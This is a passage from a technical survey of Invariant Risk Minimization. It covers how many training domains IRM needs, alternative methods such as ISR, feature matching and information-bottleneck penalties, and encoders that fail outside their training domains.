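*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* makes this criticism and adds that the theorem doesn't show what happens with fewer domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. The formula requires more than three domains for the three-variable regression, where two were enough.

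### The threshold in a Gaussian model

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who wrote *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a classification model in which they could look for the exact point at which IRM starts to work. The label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Two hidden Gaussian vectors depend on it:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

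The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The $d_e$ unstable features in $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain. The input is a linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$ from which both can be recovered, and each domain has unlimited data.

If a feature is Gaussian given the label $y$, with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$, the log-odds of the label are linear in the feature, with weight $2m/s^2$. For several features, the weights are $2\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix given the label.

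By the theorem, IRM succeeds if and only if the number of training domains exceeds $d_e$. Above this threshold, every encoder whose shared optimal decoder is nonzero ignores $z_e$. At or below it, the feasible encoder with the lowest training risk always uses $z_e$.

To see why too few domains are a problem, look for a direction $p$ of length 1 that satisfies

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu$$

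in every training domain, for some constant $\tilde\mu$. This is one linear equation per domain in $d_e$ unknowns, so it has a solution if there are at most $d_e$ domains and their means are linearly independent. The feature $p \cdot z_e$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best weight is $2\tilde\mu$ in all of them. An encoder that outputs both $z_c$ and $p \cdot z_e$ is therefore feasible. It also has lower risk than $z_c$ alone, because it carries more information about the label.

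This encoder satisfies the full IRM constraint because the probability of the label given its features is the same in every training domain. A more flexible decoder would therefore not rule it out. The false solutions in the two-bit model, by contrast, passed only because IRMv1 tests just a multiplier.

The other half of the theorem is easiest to see when all the variances are equal. The encoder's output $Az_c + Bz_e$ then has the same covariance in every domain, so a shared decoder requires its mean $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$ to be the same too. $B$ must therefore map the difference between any two domains' values of $\mu_e$ to zero. If $d_e + 1$ domains have values of $\mu_e$ in general position (none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), these differences span all $d_e$ dimensions, so $B$ must be zero.

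When the variances differ, the paper's count of $d_e + 1$ domains is one too low. Its proof requires a certain ratio of variances to differ between domains, but with exactly $d_e + 1$ domains in general position the ratio is always the same. In a counterexample with one unstable feature, that feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first domain, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The single invariant feature has mean 0.5 and variance 1. The encoder $1.618\,z_c + z_e$ then has mean 1.81 and variance 3.62 in the first domain, and mean 2.81 and variance 5.62 in the second. The best weight, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 1 in both. This encoder is 83% accurate in the first domain and 88% in the second, compared with 69% for the invariant feature, so IRM selects it instead, even though there are more domains than unstable features. Adding one more domain generally rules out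 such encoders.

With three invariant and six unstable features, the paper's threshold is seven domains. The 2019 theorem requires at least ten if the encoder outputs exactly the three invariant features. Rosenfeld and his co-authors simulated this case, in which the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the unstable features allowed almost perfect accuracy until the test reversed the unstable features' link to the label. With up to six domains, IRM usually matched ERM and did just as badly on the reversed test. With more than six, its accuracy was close to that of the best invariant predictor.

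A few runs succeeded with exactly six domains. The researchers suspect this is because the misleading solution is then a single point, which training can miss. Training was also unstable. It often collapsed to the ERM solution, and they had to search for a penalty weight and learning rate that worked across all five runs. Even in this favourable case, having enough domains did not ensure that the algorithm found the right solution.

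### A worked example with two unstable features

This example has one invariant feature, with mean 0.5, and two unstable features, with means $(1,0)$ in the first training domain and $(0,1)$ in the second. Every variance is 1, and both labels are equally common.

The two means differ along the direction $(1,-1)$, so a feasible encoder can use the unstable features only through the perpendicular direction, $p = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The feature $p \cdot z_e$ has mean $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ and best weight $\sqrt2$ in both domains. If the unstable means are $(-1,-1)$ in a new domain, the feature's mean there is $-\sqrt2$, so the decoder's weight has the wrong sign.

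| Features used | Accuracy in both training domains | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% |
| $p \cdot z_e$ only | 76% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 19% |

IRM selects the encoder in the last row. ERM with a linear classifier arrives at the same predictor, because the pooled data are symmetric in the two unstable features and ERM therefore gives them equal weight. The second row illustrates another theorem from the paper. When the labels are equally common, a predictor that uses only $p \cdot z_e$ beats the best invariant one in every domain where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ (here 0.71) exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ (here 0.5).

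A third training domain with mean $(1,-1)$ rules out the misleading encoder. The mean of $p \cdot z_e$ is zero there, so its best weight is zero instead of $\sqrt2$. The differences between the three means span both dimensions, and no other combination of the unstable features has the same optimal decoder in all three domains.

However, having enough domains does not by itself rule out the encoder. A third domain with mean $(2,-1)$ is very different from the first two, but the mean of $p \cdot z_e$ is still 0.71, so the encoder remains feasible. The same is true of any domain whose two means add up to 1.

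With only the original two domains, no other method could reject $p \cdot z_e$ either without further information, because given the label, this feature has exactly the distribution that a truly invariant feature with mean 0.71 would have. Keeping the feature would be right if the two means added up to 1 in every possible domain.

The number of domains needed therefore depends on how many directions the unstable features can move in. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related linear-Gaussian model. Its general condition requires enough domains to cover all the unstable dimensions, but fewer can suffice when the variation is confined to a lower-dimensional space. If the means of the unstable features are the same in every training domain, its criterion cannot identify the invariant features.

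The same ambiguity arises when the learner observes the features directly. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates problems with two inputs and 200 samples per domain. In two of its examples, two sets of inputs were invariant across the first two domains, but only one remained invariant when a third domain was added. The paper's method returns a probability for each set, so a user with two domains can at least see that the data support more than one set.

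### Success without causes

The analysis so far counts recovering $z_c$ as success, but $z_c$ need not cause the label. As written, the model draws the label first and then the features, which makes $z_c$ an effect of the label. The model can also be read as drawing $z_c$ first and then the label, through a logistic regression on $z_c$ with weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$. Both readings produce the same data in every domain, so, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* states, the data alone cannot settle the direction of cause and effect.

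As with vessel damage in the eye-clinic example, an effect satisfies the IRM constraint here only because the label frequencies are the same in every domain.

Some authors still state the causal claim without this qualification. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features if the domains are diverse enough. For the proof, it refers to Theorem 1 of the 2019 IRM paper, but that paper has no Theorem 1. The 2019 theorem on linear mixtures does not assume a causal graph, and it requires only that $Z_1$ have a stable linear relationship with the target. Arjovsky and colleagues mention causes as one example of variables with such a relationship.

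In an earlier proof, Fokoué reasons that a feature must be causal if its relationship to the target never changes. The Gaussian model allows a counterexample, in which an effect of the target also has a stable relationship to it.

The proposition is easier to defend if "diverse enough" includes experiments on the features themselves. Setting $z_c$ by hand would break its link to the label if $z_c were an effect of the label, but not if it were a cause. Arjovsky's proof that invariance implies causation relied on such experiments, one for every possible input. The domains in the Gaussian theorem change only the unstable features, so no number of them would show whether $z_c$ is a cause or an effect.

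### Recovering the invariant subspace directly

Rosenfeld and his co-authors expect complex data to have far more unstable dimensions than training domains, and their paper's result for nonlinear mixtures is even more pessimistic. Several groups have looked for methods that need fewer domains. These methods use properties of the data that IRM ignores, which means assuming more about how domains differ.

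Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, work in the same Gaussian model but avoid the two-level problem. Their first method, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

1. Average the inputs with label $+1$ in each domain.
2. Find the directions in which these averages do not vary between domains, using principal component analysis.
3. Project the data onto those directions and train an ordinary linear classifier.

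The averages differ only because of the unstable features, so with $d_e + 1$ domains in general position, the directions along which the averages do not vary are exactly the invariant ones. In the worked example with three domains, the averages lie in a plane, and the direction perpendicular to it is the invariant feature. With two domains, the averages differ along a single line. This leaves two directions along which they do not vary, and a method that must keep just one would have no basis for choosing between them.

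ISR-Mean thus needs about as many domains as IRM, but is easier to optimise. Principal component analysis has a standard exact solution and the classifier's loss is convex, so training cannot stop at a poor local minimum. ISR-Mean also makes no assumption about the variances.

The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead. If $B$ is now the part of the mixing matrix that acts on $z_e$, the covariance of the inputs with label $+1$ differs between two domains by

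$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

which contains no trace of the invariant features. The directions in which this difference vanishes are again the invariant ones. Two domains are enough, however many unstable features there are.

This works because a feature that satisfies IRM's constraint can still differ between domains in other ways. The misleading feature $p \cdot z_e$ has variance $\sigma_e^2$, so when the variances differ, its distribution given the label also differs, even though its best weight does not. In the worked example every variance is 1, so the difference of covariances is zero and ISR-Cov cannot identify the invariant features. ISR-Cov also requires the invariant features to have exactly the same covariance in both domains, and both methods need the number of invariant features to keep as an input.

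Wang and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with five invariant and five unstable features and 10,000 samples per domain. On the problems closest to the Gaussian model, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with more than five domains, while IRMv1 needed more domains than ISR-Mean. ISR-Cov matched the ideal predictor with two or more domains, provided the variances differed.

They also applied the methods to features from trained neural networks, where the Gaussian assumptions do not hold. One dataset, Waterbirds, combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. They treated the two backgrounds as two domains and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For networks trained with ERM, this accuracy rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For networks trained to minimise the loss on the worst combination,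 it was 90.8% before the methods were applied and 90.4% or 91.0% after, depending on the method. The methods therefore improved a weak final layer but added little to networks already trained with the same background labels.

Having more classes can also reduce the number of domains needed. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) point out that the original model makes the two class means exact opposites, so the second class adds no information. If the class means can vary freely, each of $k$ classes supplies its own set of differences between domains, and about $d_e/k + 1$ domains suffice. With ten classes and 50 unstable features, that is six domains instead of 51. This requires the classes to shift in different directions. The paper also adapts the method to regression with features that cause the target, where it again needs $d_e + 1$ domains.

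### Matching features in rounds

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the covariance of the unstable features to take any form in each domain, as long as it includes some random variation. They prove that the number of domains needed then grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$.

The algorithm divides the domains into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it finds the largest set of directions in which the features have the same second moments, given the label, in all domains of the group, and discards the rest. It always keeps the truly invariant features. It also keeps some combinations of unstable features, because their moments can be made to match across a few domains, but a combination chosen to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining unstable dimensions,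 so removing a thousand would take around ten rounds, each with its own small group of domains.

IRM still fails despite the extra variation. Chen and colleagues prove that with $d_e$ or fewer domains and linearly independent means, some single feature built only from unstable ones has the same optimal decoder in every domain. As in the three-variable regression, each domain restricts the possible encoders to an ellipsoid that passes through zero. These ellipsoids generally meet at an even number of points, so they must also meet somewhere other than zero.

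Feature matching achieves the logarithmic number of domains under a strong assumption, that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. This rules out causes whose frequency changes, such as exposure to the toxin in the two towns. The covariances must also vary randomly in every direction, and the algorithm must be given the number of invariant features. Chen and colleagues mention that a simpler algorithm would need only a constant number of domains in their model, but they consider it too brittle for use elsewhere.

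In simulations with three invariant and 32 unstable features, feature matching needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM. On handwritten digits with an added row of misleading noise, the researchers expected the matching stage to miss the features that identify the digit, because it doesn't account for how well features predict the label, so they matched features while training the classifier. Matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last layer, but this supports the general idea rather than the algorithm in the theorem.

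### Looking for a small set of features

Sparse methods assume that only a few features are invariant and search for a small set. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (Du and Banerjee, 2025) studies a regression with three types of feature. Invariant features determine the target up to noise. Unstable features are noisy copies of the target, and the amount of noise depends on the domain. Random features are unrelated to the target.

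Choosing features is easier than separating a mixture, since each feature is already either stable or unstable. The method would fail if the features were rotated, because every coordinate would then contain some unstable information. The noise in each unstable feature must also differ between at least two domains. If it does, two domains can be enough for any number of unstable features.

The guarantee concerns sample size. Let $d_{\mathrm{inv}}$ be the number of invariant features, $d$ the total number and $m$ the number of domains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the invariant set has a lower penalised loss than any other set of at most $d_{\mathrm{inv}}$ features if each domain supplies on the order of

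$$\mathrm{poly}(d_{\mathrm{inv}})\,\log\frac{m\,d}{\delta}$$

samples. Adding thousands of useless features therefore costs little extra data. Without the limit on the number of features, a linear model with more features than samples can fit the training data perfectly in every domain at once, which leaves IRM's penalty at zero. Du and Banerjee also correct an earlier analysis in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which confused averages over the sample with averages over the whole distribution.

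There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features from 1,000, so checking every set is infeasible. Du and Banerjee instead use iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step on the IRMv1 objective and then sets all but the largest weights to zero. They prove a bound on the error of the resulting weights.

They tested this on images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, which is the stable part. IRMv1 alone reached 52.9% accuracy, the earlier sparse method 57.3% and the new one 62.4%, compared with 77.9% for a network that saw only the photograph. On a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, the earlier sparse method did better than the new one, with 65.2% against 63.0%.

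In the photograph experiment, the sparse methods kept 88% of the weights. The theorem describes a small invariant set among many useless features, so an improvement from removing 12% of the weights is weak evidence about whether the network fits that description.

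## Cows and camels in a linear model: when the stable features already determine the label

In the Gaussian mixture, the unstable features held information about the label that the stable ones lacked, and with enough domains IRM could detect that this information was unreliable. In a cow photograph, the animal's shape alone may determine the label. The background then adds no information about the label, and the IRM constraint no longer rules out using it, however many domains there are.

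### Six small tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, a group that included three of IRM's four inventors, designed six artificial problems for checking methods of this kind. By default each has three training domains, 10,000 examples per domain, and five stable and five unstable features. Three of the problems present these features directly:

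1. Causes and effects: a ten-input version of the three-variable regression. The variance of the causes and of the target's noise is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three domains.
2. Cows and camels: the animal features are close to 0.01 for a cow and −0.01 for a camel, and the sign of their sum is the label. The background features are close to 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The usual background accompanies the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples.
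3. Small margin: the label shifts the stable features slightly, in the same direction everywhere. It shifts the unstable features much further, in a direction that differs between domains.

The other three problems scramble these features with one random rotation for all domains.

For the test, Aubin and colleagues shuffled the unstable features among the examples of each domain, so that only a model that ignores them does well. To show what error is attainable, they also trained an "oracle" by running ERM on data with the unstable features shuffled. The table averages their results over the three domains.

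| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.42 |
| The same, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Cows and camels (share wrong) | 42% | 45% | 0% |
| The same, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin (share wrong) | 48% | 49% | 0% |
| The same, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 0% |

IRMv1 closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle on the regression, but did no better than ERM on the two classification problems. Its errors on cows and camels were 43%, 50% and 42% in the three domains, the same errors a classifier would make if it used only the background. In the first domain, for example, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass, so after shuffling, animal and background disagree in $0.3 \times 0.68 + 0.7 \times 0.32 = 43\%$ of examples.

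Two other methods failed most of the tests. AND-mask, which updates a weight only if most domains agree on the direction, had an error of 34% on the small-margin problem and 47% when the inputs were scrambled. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the domains' gradients, did worse than ERM on the regression. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), which proposed IGA, leaves the regression out of its tests because the target's distribution given the stable features changes between domains in that problem. Only the conditional mean stays fixed, which is enough for IRM.

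IRMv1 failed on the small-margin problem because three domains are too few for five unstable dimensions. With about six domains, it came close to the oracle. Adding domains did not fix its failure on cows and camels, where plain ERM did better.

Passing the regression test is also weaker evidence for IRMv1 than it looks. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable, and that it can then generalise worse than ERM.

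### Full and partial information

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain the difference between these problems by how much the stable features reveal. Let $\Phi^*$ be the encoder that keeps only the stable features. They are fully informative if, in every domain,

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e),$$

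which means that once they are known, the rest of the input contains no further information about the label. Otherwise they are partially informative. Labels may still be noisy in the fully informative case, provided that no other feature helps to predict the noise.

The animal features are fully informative. The stable features in the regression and the small-margin problem are only partially informative. The same is true of the digit in the original Colored MNIST, where colour helps to predict which labels were flipped. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the stable features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because people look at the object. An exception is a blurred photograph, where the annotator may rely on the background.

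A small example shows why the constraint fails when the stable features fully determine the label. Let the shape $a$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background $b$ be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background matches the animal 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. The encoder keeps both features, and the decoder answers "cow" when $a + 0.5b$ is positive.

| Shape $a$ | Background $b$ | Share in domain 1 | Share in domain 2 | $a + 0.5b$ | Label |
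|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 40% | 1.5 | cow |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | cow |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | 10% | −0.5 | camel |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | 40% | −1.5 | camel |

The decoder makes no errors in either domain, so it is optimal in both and the encoder is feasible. The encoder also achieves the lowest possible risk, as does the encoder that keeps only the shape. A third domain with a different match rate would change how often each combination of features occurs, but not its label. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the chance that a green 7 has label 1 differs between domains, which shows that colour is not a stable feature.

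The extra feature does no harm as long as $b$ stays at 1 or −1. If a new domain has a cow on a background with $b = -3$, sandier than any in training, the score is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the model predicts "camel". Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some domains and finitely many examples from each. In this case, even unlimited examples from any number of domains like the first two would not determine whether the model uses the extra feature.

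### What the training data must cover

Ahuja and colleagues turn this example into theorems about a linear classification model,

$$Y = \mathbf{1}[w^* \cdot Z_1 \ge 0] \oplus N, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2),$$

where $Z_1$ holds the stable features, $Z_2$ the unstable ones and $S$ is an invertible matrix. The noise $N$ flips the label with the same probability $q < 1/2$ in every domain, independently of all the features. Success means an error of $q$, the lowest possible, in every domain that could occur.

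Their first theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee success if the stable features are bounded in training, leave a gap around the boundary between the classes, and may later take any value. For example, let the true label depend on the sign of the first of two stable features, and suppose that in training the first is always at least 1 in absolute value and the second at most 1. The tilted boundary $z_1 + 0.5z_2 = 0$ gives every training example the same label as the true boundary, so either could have produced the data. The two boundaries disagree at $(1, -3)$, and one of them has an error of $1-q$ in a domain concentrated there.

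Linear regression does not have this problem because it predicts a number, so changing the slope changes the predictions on the training data. In classification, different boundaries can assign the same labels to that data.

Classification therefore needs an assumption about supports, where the support of a feature is the set of values it can take. Ahuja and colleagues require every value of the stable features that could occur to have occurred in some training domain, though its frequency may change. What happens next depends on the unstable features:

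- If every possible combination of stable and unstable values has also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even when their solutions use the unstable features.
- If the unstable features were bounded in training but can later take any value, ERM and IRM both fail. Their solutions include classifiers with some weight on an unstable feature, and a large enough value of that feature reverses the answer.

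"Fail" here means that nothing in the objective excludes the bad classifiers. A particular training run could still find a good one.

The theorem does not by itself explain the 45% error on cows and camels. Every pairing of animal and background already occurs in training, so an exact solution of ERM or IRM would still classify the examples correctly after the backgrounds are shuffled. The error probably arises in training, as Aubin and colleagues suggest. The animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so using them requires very large weights, which gradient descent reaches slowly. The IRMv1 penalty helps little during this time, because a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on just 1% to 5% of training examples, and the bound in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* implies that its penalty is therefore small.

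### Preferring the encoder with less entropy

To exclude the redundant feature, Ahuja and colleagues borrow an idea called the information bottleneck, which is to compress the input as far as possible while keeping what predicts the label. They measure compression by entropy $H$, the average amount of information in the output, and solve

$$\min_{w,\Phi} \sum_e H\big(w \cdot \Phi(X^e)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average risk} \le r$$

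together with the usual IRM constraint. In the example above, the score $a + 0.5b$ takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits in the first domain and 1.72 in the second. The shape alone has 1 bit in both and makes no errors, so it wins. The background alone also has 1 bit, but the limit on risk excludes it.

The general proof assumes that in training the unstable features are noisy linear functions of the stable ones, $Z_2 = AZ_1 + W$, where the noise $W$ is bounded, has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. Any score that uses $Z_2$ splits into a part that depends on $Z_1$ and a part that depends on $W$. If the score has the right sign for every value of the noise, it keeps that sign when the noise part is removed. Removing independent noise also lowers the entropy, so the best solution puts no weight on $Z_2$. With scrambled data, a penalty on the number of inputs could not eliminate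 $Z_2$ in the same way.

Entropy is hard to minimise by gradient descent, so the practical method penalises the variance of the output. Among distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a small variance limits the entropy. The objective becomes

$$\sum_e \Big(R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

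In the cow example, we can check that variance does the job. Take the score $w_a a + w_b b$ and set $\lambda = 0$. Let $u = w_a + w_b$ be the size of the score when the background matches the animal, and $v = w_a - w_b$ when it does not. With the exponential loss that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, and an average match rate of $p$, the objective is

$$p\,(e^{-u} + \gamma u^2) + (1-p)(e^{-v} + \gamma v^2).$$

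Both brackets have their minimum at the same point, so $u = v$ and $w_b = 0$. Without the penalty, $u$ and $v$ grow forever, and the background's share of the weight shrinks only slowly. For $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, the penalty provably reduces the ratio $w_b/w_a$ to 0.001 while ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09. This faster decline is probably more relevant to the cows-and-camels test than the theorem about supports.

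The IRM constraint is still useful when the stable features are only partially informative, because a misleading feature can then lower both the risk and the entropy. Ahuja and colleagues construct a case that needs both the IRM constraint and the entropy term. The constraint removes an unstable feature that copies the label with noise that varies between domains. Another unstable feature is a noisy copy of the stable feature, which only the entropy term removes. For linear regression with partial information, they prove that the combined method keeps IRM's guarantee from the 2019 theorem.

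### Results with the variance penalty

The table gives test accuracy. For the wildlife camera images of Beery and colleagues, the test images came from a place absent from training. The last row uses photographed objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds, with new colours in the test.

| Data | Stable features | ERM | ERM + variance | IRMv1 | IRMv1 + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, 3 domains | full | 58% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
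| Cows and camels, 6 domains | full | 63% | 98% | 54% | 57% |
| Small margin, 6 domains | partial | 67% | 74% | 86% | 81% |
| Colored MNIST, covariate shift, ten classes | full | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, original | partial | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife cameras | full | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | full | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

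The variance penalty helped ERM most where the stable features are fully informative, and the IRMv1 penalty mattered more where they are not. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two penalties when nobody knows which case applies. But with six domains, the combination did hardly better than IRMv1 alone on cows and camels, which makes it less attractive. For the objects on coloured backgrounds, they suggest that better tuning would let the method put more weight on the variance term.

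Some of the improvements are also smaller than they look. The 50.2% score on the original Colored MNIST matches random guessing. The researchers tuned all the methods on that dataset using images from the test domain, and when they tuned on training domains instead, every method scored below 20%. In the ten-class version, the oracle reached 99%, so most of the gap remained. The wildlife result averages only three runs, and ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points.

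*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) adopts the same idea and proposes choosing, among the features that satisfy the invariance constraint, the one that retains the least information about the input. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares several versions of IRM by how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and its results support adding the bottleneck. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) still uses the distinction between fully and partially informative features.

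### When the unstable feature is the simpler one

The entropy argument depends on the unstable feature having higher entropy than the stable one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example where the reverse is true. The stable feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign is the label. The unstable feature is 1 or −1 according to the label in one training domain, and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other. Both features predict every training label, but the unstable one has 1 bit of entropy and the stable one has 2.58. The method therefore selects the unstable feature, and if its sign reverses in a new domain, every prediction is wrong.

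They prove that the method fails whenever a linear boundary on the unstable features separates the classes in all training domains and those features have lower entropy than the stable ones. Such a boundary is likely when there are many unstable dimensions and few domains, as with images. In a ten-dimensional test of this kind with three domains, adding the variance penalty raised the error from 18% for ERM and 21% for IRM to 50% for both, which is no better than guessing. But these comparisons are sensitive to tuning. On another of their tests, with one training domain, IRM's error fell from 50% to zero when they tried ten settings instead of three.

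The proposed remedy adds information from a human labeller. The algorithm learns a low-entropy feature, then constructs two inputs that differ greatly in that feature and agree in everything else, and the person labels both. If the labels are the same, the algorithm discards the feature and repeats the search on what remains. This works even with a single domain, and it needs a weaker assumption than full coverage of the stable features, namely that any linear rule that is best for them in training remains best in the new domain. On Colored MNIST the method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for IRM with the variance penalty and 20% for IRM alone. However, someone must be able to label the artificial inputs, which may not look like anything real.

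These guarantees concern linear classifiers on linearly mixed features. For nonlinear mixtures, Ahuja and colleagues propose recovering the hidden features first and then applying their method to them. They note, however, that the best available recovery techniques need strong assumptions about how those features depend on one another.

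## A nonlinear mixture: an encoder that looks invariant in training and fails elsewhere

No single matrix describes how a camera turns an animal and its surroundings into pixels. For a linear mixture, having more training domains than unstable features was enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* extends its Gaussian model to nonlinear mixtures by writing the input as $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ can be any function that never maps two different sets of features to the same input. The encoder can also be any function, so it can behave one way where the training data lie and differently elsewhere.

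### Balls around the training data

For simplicity, let every unstable feature have variance 1. In training domain $e$, the unstable features of an example with label $y$ scatter around the point $y\mu_e$. For each training domain, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$, with $\epsilon$ a little above 1, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be all the balls together. The encoder first undoes the mixing and then outputs

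$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \in \mathcal{B}, \\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The decoder gives $z_c$ its best weights and $z_e$ the weights ERM would give it. The predictor is therefore identical to the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls and to the ERM predictor outside them.

Almost all training examples lie inside. The squared distance of an example from its centre is a sum of $d_e$ squared standard Gaussian variables, which averages $d_e$ and rarely strays far from it. The probability that it exceeds $\epsilon d_e$ is at most

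$$p = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\big(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\big)\Big).$$

With $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the constructed predictor can differ from the ideal one only where the squared distance exceeds 1,500. The squared distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The bound is $e^{-31.25} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-14}$, so the two predictors differ on at most about 3 in $10^{14}$ training examples. A dataset of a trillion images would most likely contain no such example. At the same $\epsilon$, the bound rises to 4% for 100 unstable features and 73% for ten.

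The penalty, which is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to the whole decoder, is smaller still. Examples inside the balls contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Their $z_e$ coordinates are zero, and the weights on $z_c$ are already optimal there because the balls come in mirror-image pairs and examples with either label are equally likely to fall inside. Each example outside contributes a gradient no longer than its feature vector, since the predicted and true probabilities differ by at most 1. The gradient is therefore of order $p$ and the penalty of order $p^2$. If each $\mu_e$ has a squared length of 1,000, the penalty in the worked case is below $10^{-23}$. Multiplying it by one million, the penalty weight in the Colored MNIST recipe, still leaves it below $10^{-17}$.

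ERM's predictions will often beat the ideal ones on the few training examples outside the balls. This lowers the risk by an amount proportional to $p$, which is much larger than $p^2$, so the constructed encoder can have a lower penalised objective than the ideal one even when $\lambda$ is very large. The constructed encoder is still infeasible for the exact two-level problem, because outside the balls the same features imply different label probabilities in different domains, but detecting this would take more data than anyone could collect. V-REx has the same problem, since the variance of the error rates across domains is at most $p^2/4$.

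### The same encoder in a distant domain

Suppose there are $m$ training domains, and a new domain's unstable features have mean $\mu'$. If $\mu'$ is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, the theorem says that the predictor matches ERM on all but a share

$$q = \frac{2m}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the new examples. The proof puts a flat wall between $\mu'$ and each ball, bounds the probability that an example crosses the wall, and adds up the bounds for all $2m$ balls.

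With ten training domains and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.05%, but the proof requires the new mean to be 134 away from every centre. This is much farther than necessary, because the proof takes the variance along the line between two centres to be $d_e$, although it is only 1. The squared distance of a new example from a training centre averages $\|\mu' - \mu_e\|^2 + 1000$. If the new mean is just 32 away, this average is about 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 77, so hardly any examples have a squared distance below 1,500, the threshold for being inside the ball.

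Behaving like ERM is harmful when the correlations reverse. Suppose that $\mu' = -\sum_e \alpha_e \mu_e$, a combination of the training means with its sign reversed, and that

$$\sum_e \alpha_e \|\mu_e\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\|\mu_c\|^2}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{|\beta_0|}{2} + \sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}\right).$$

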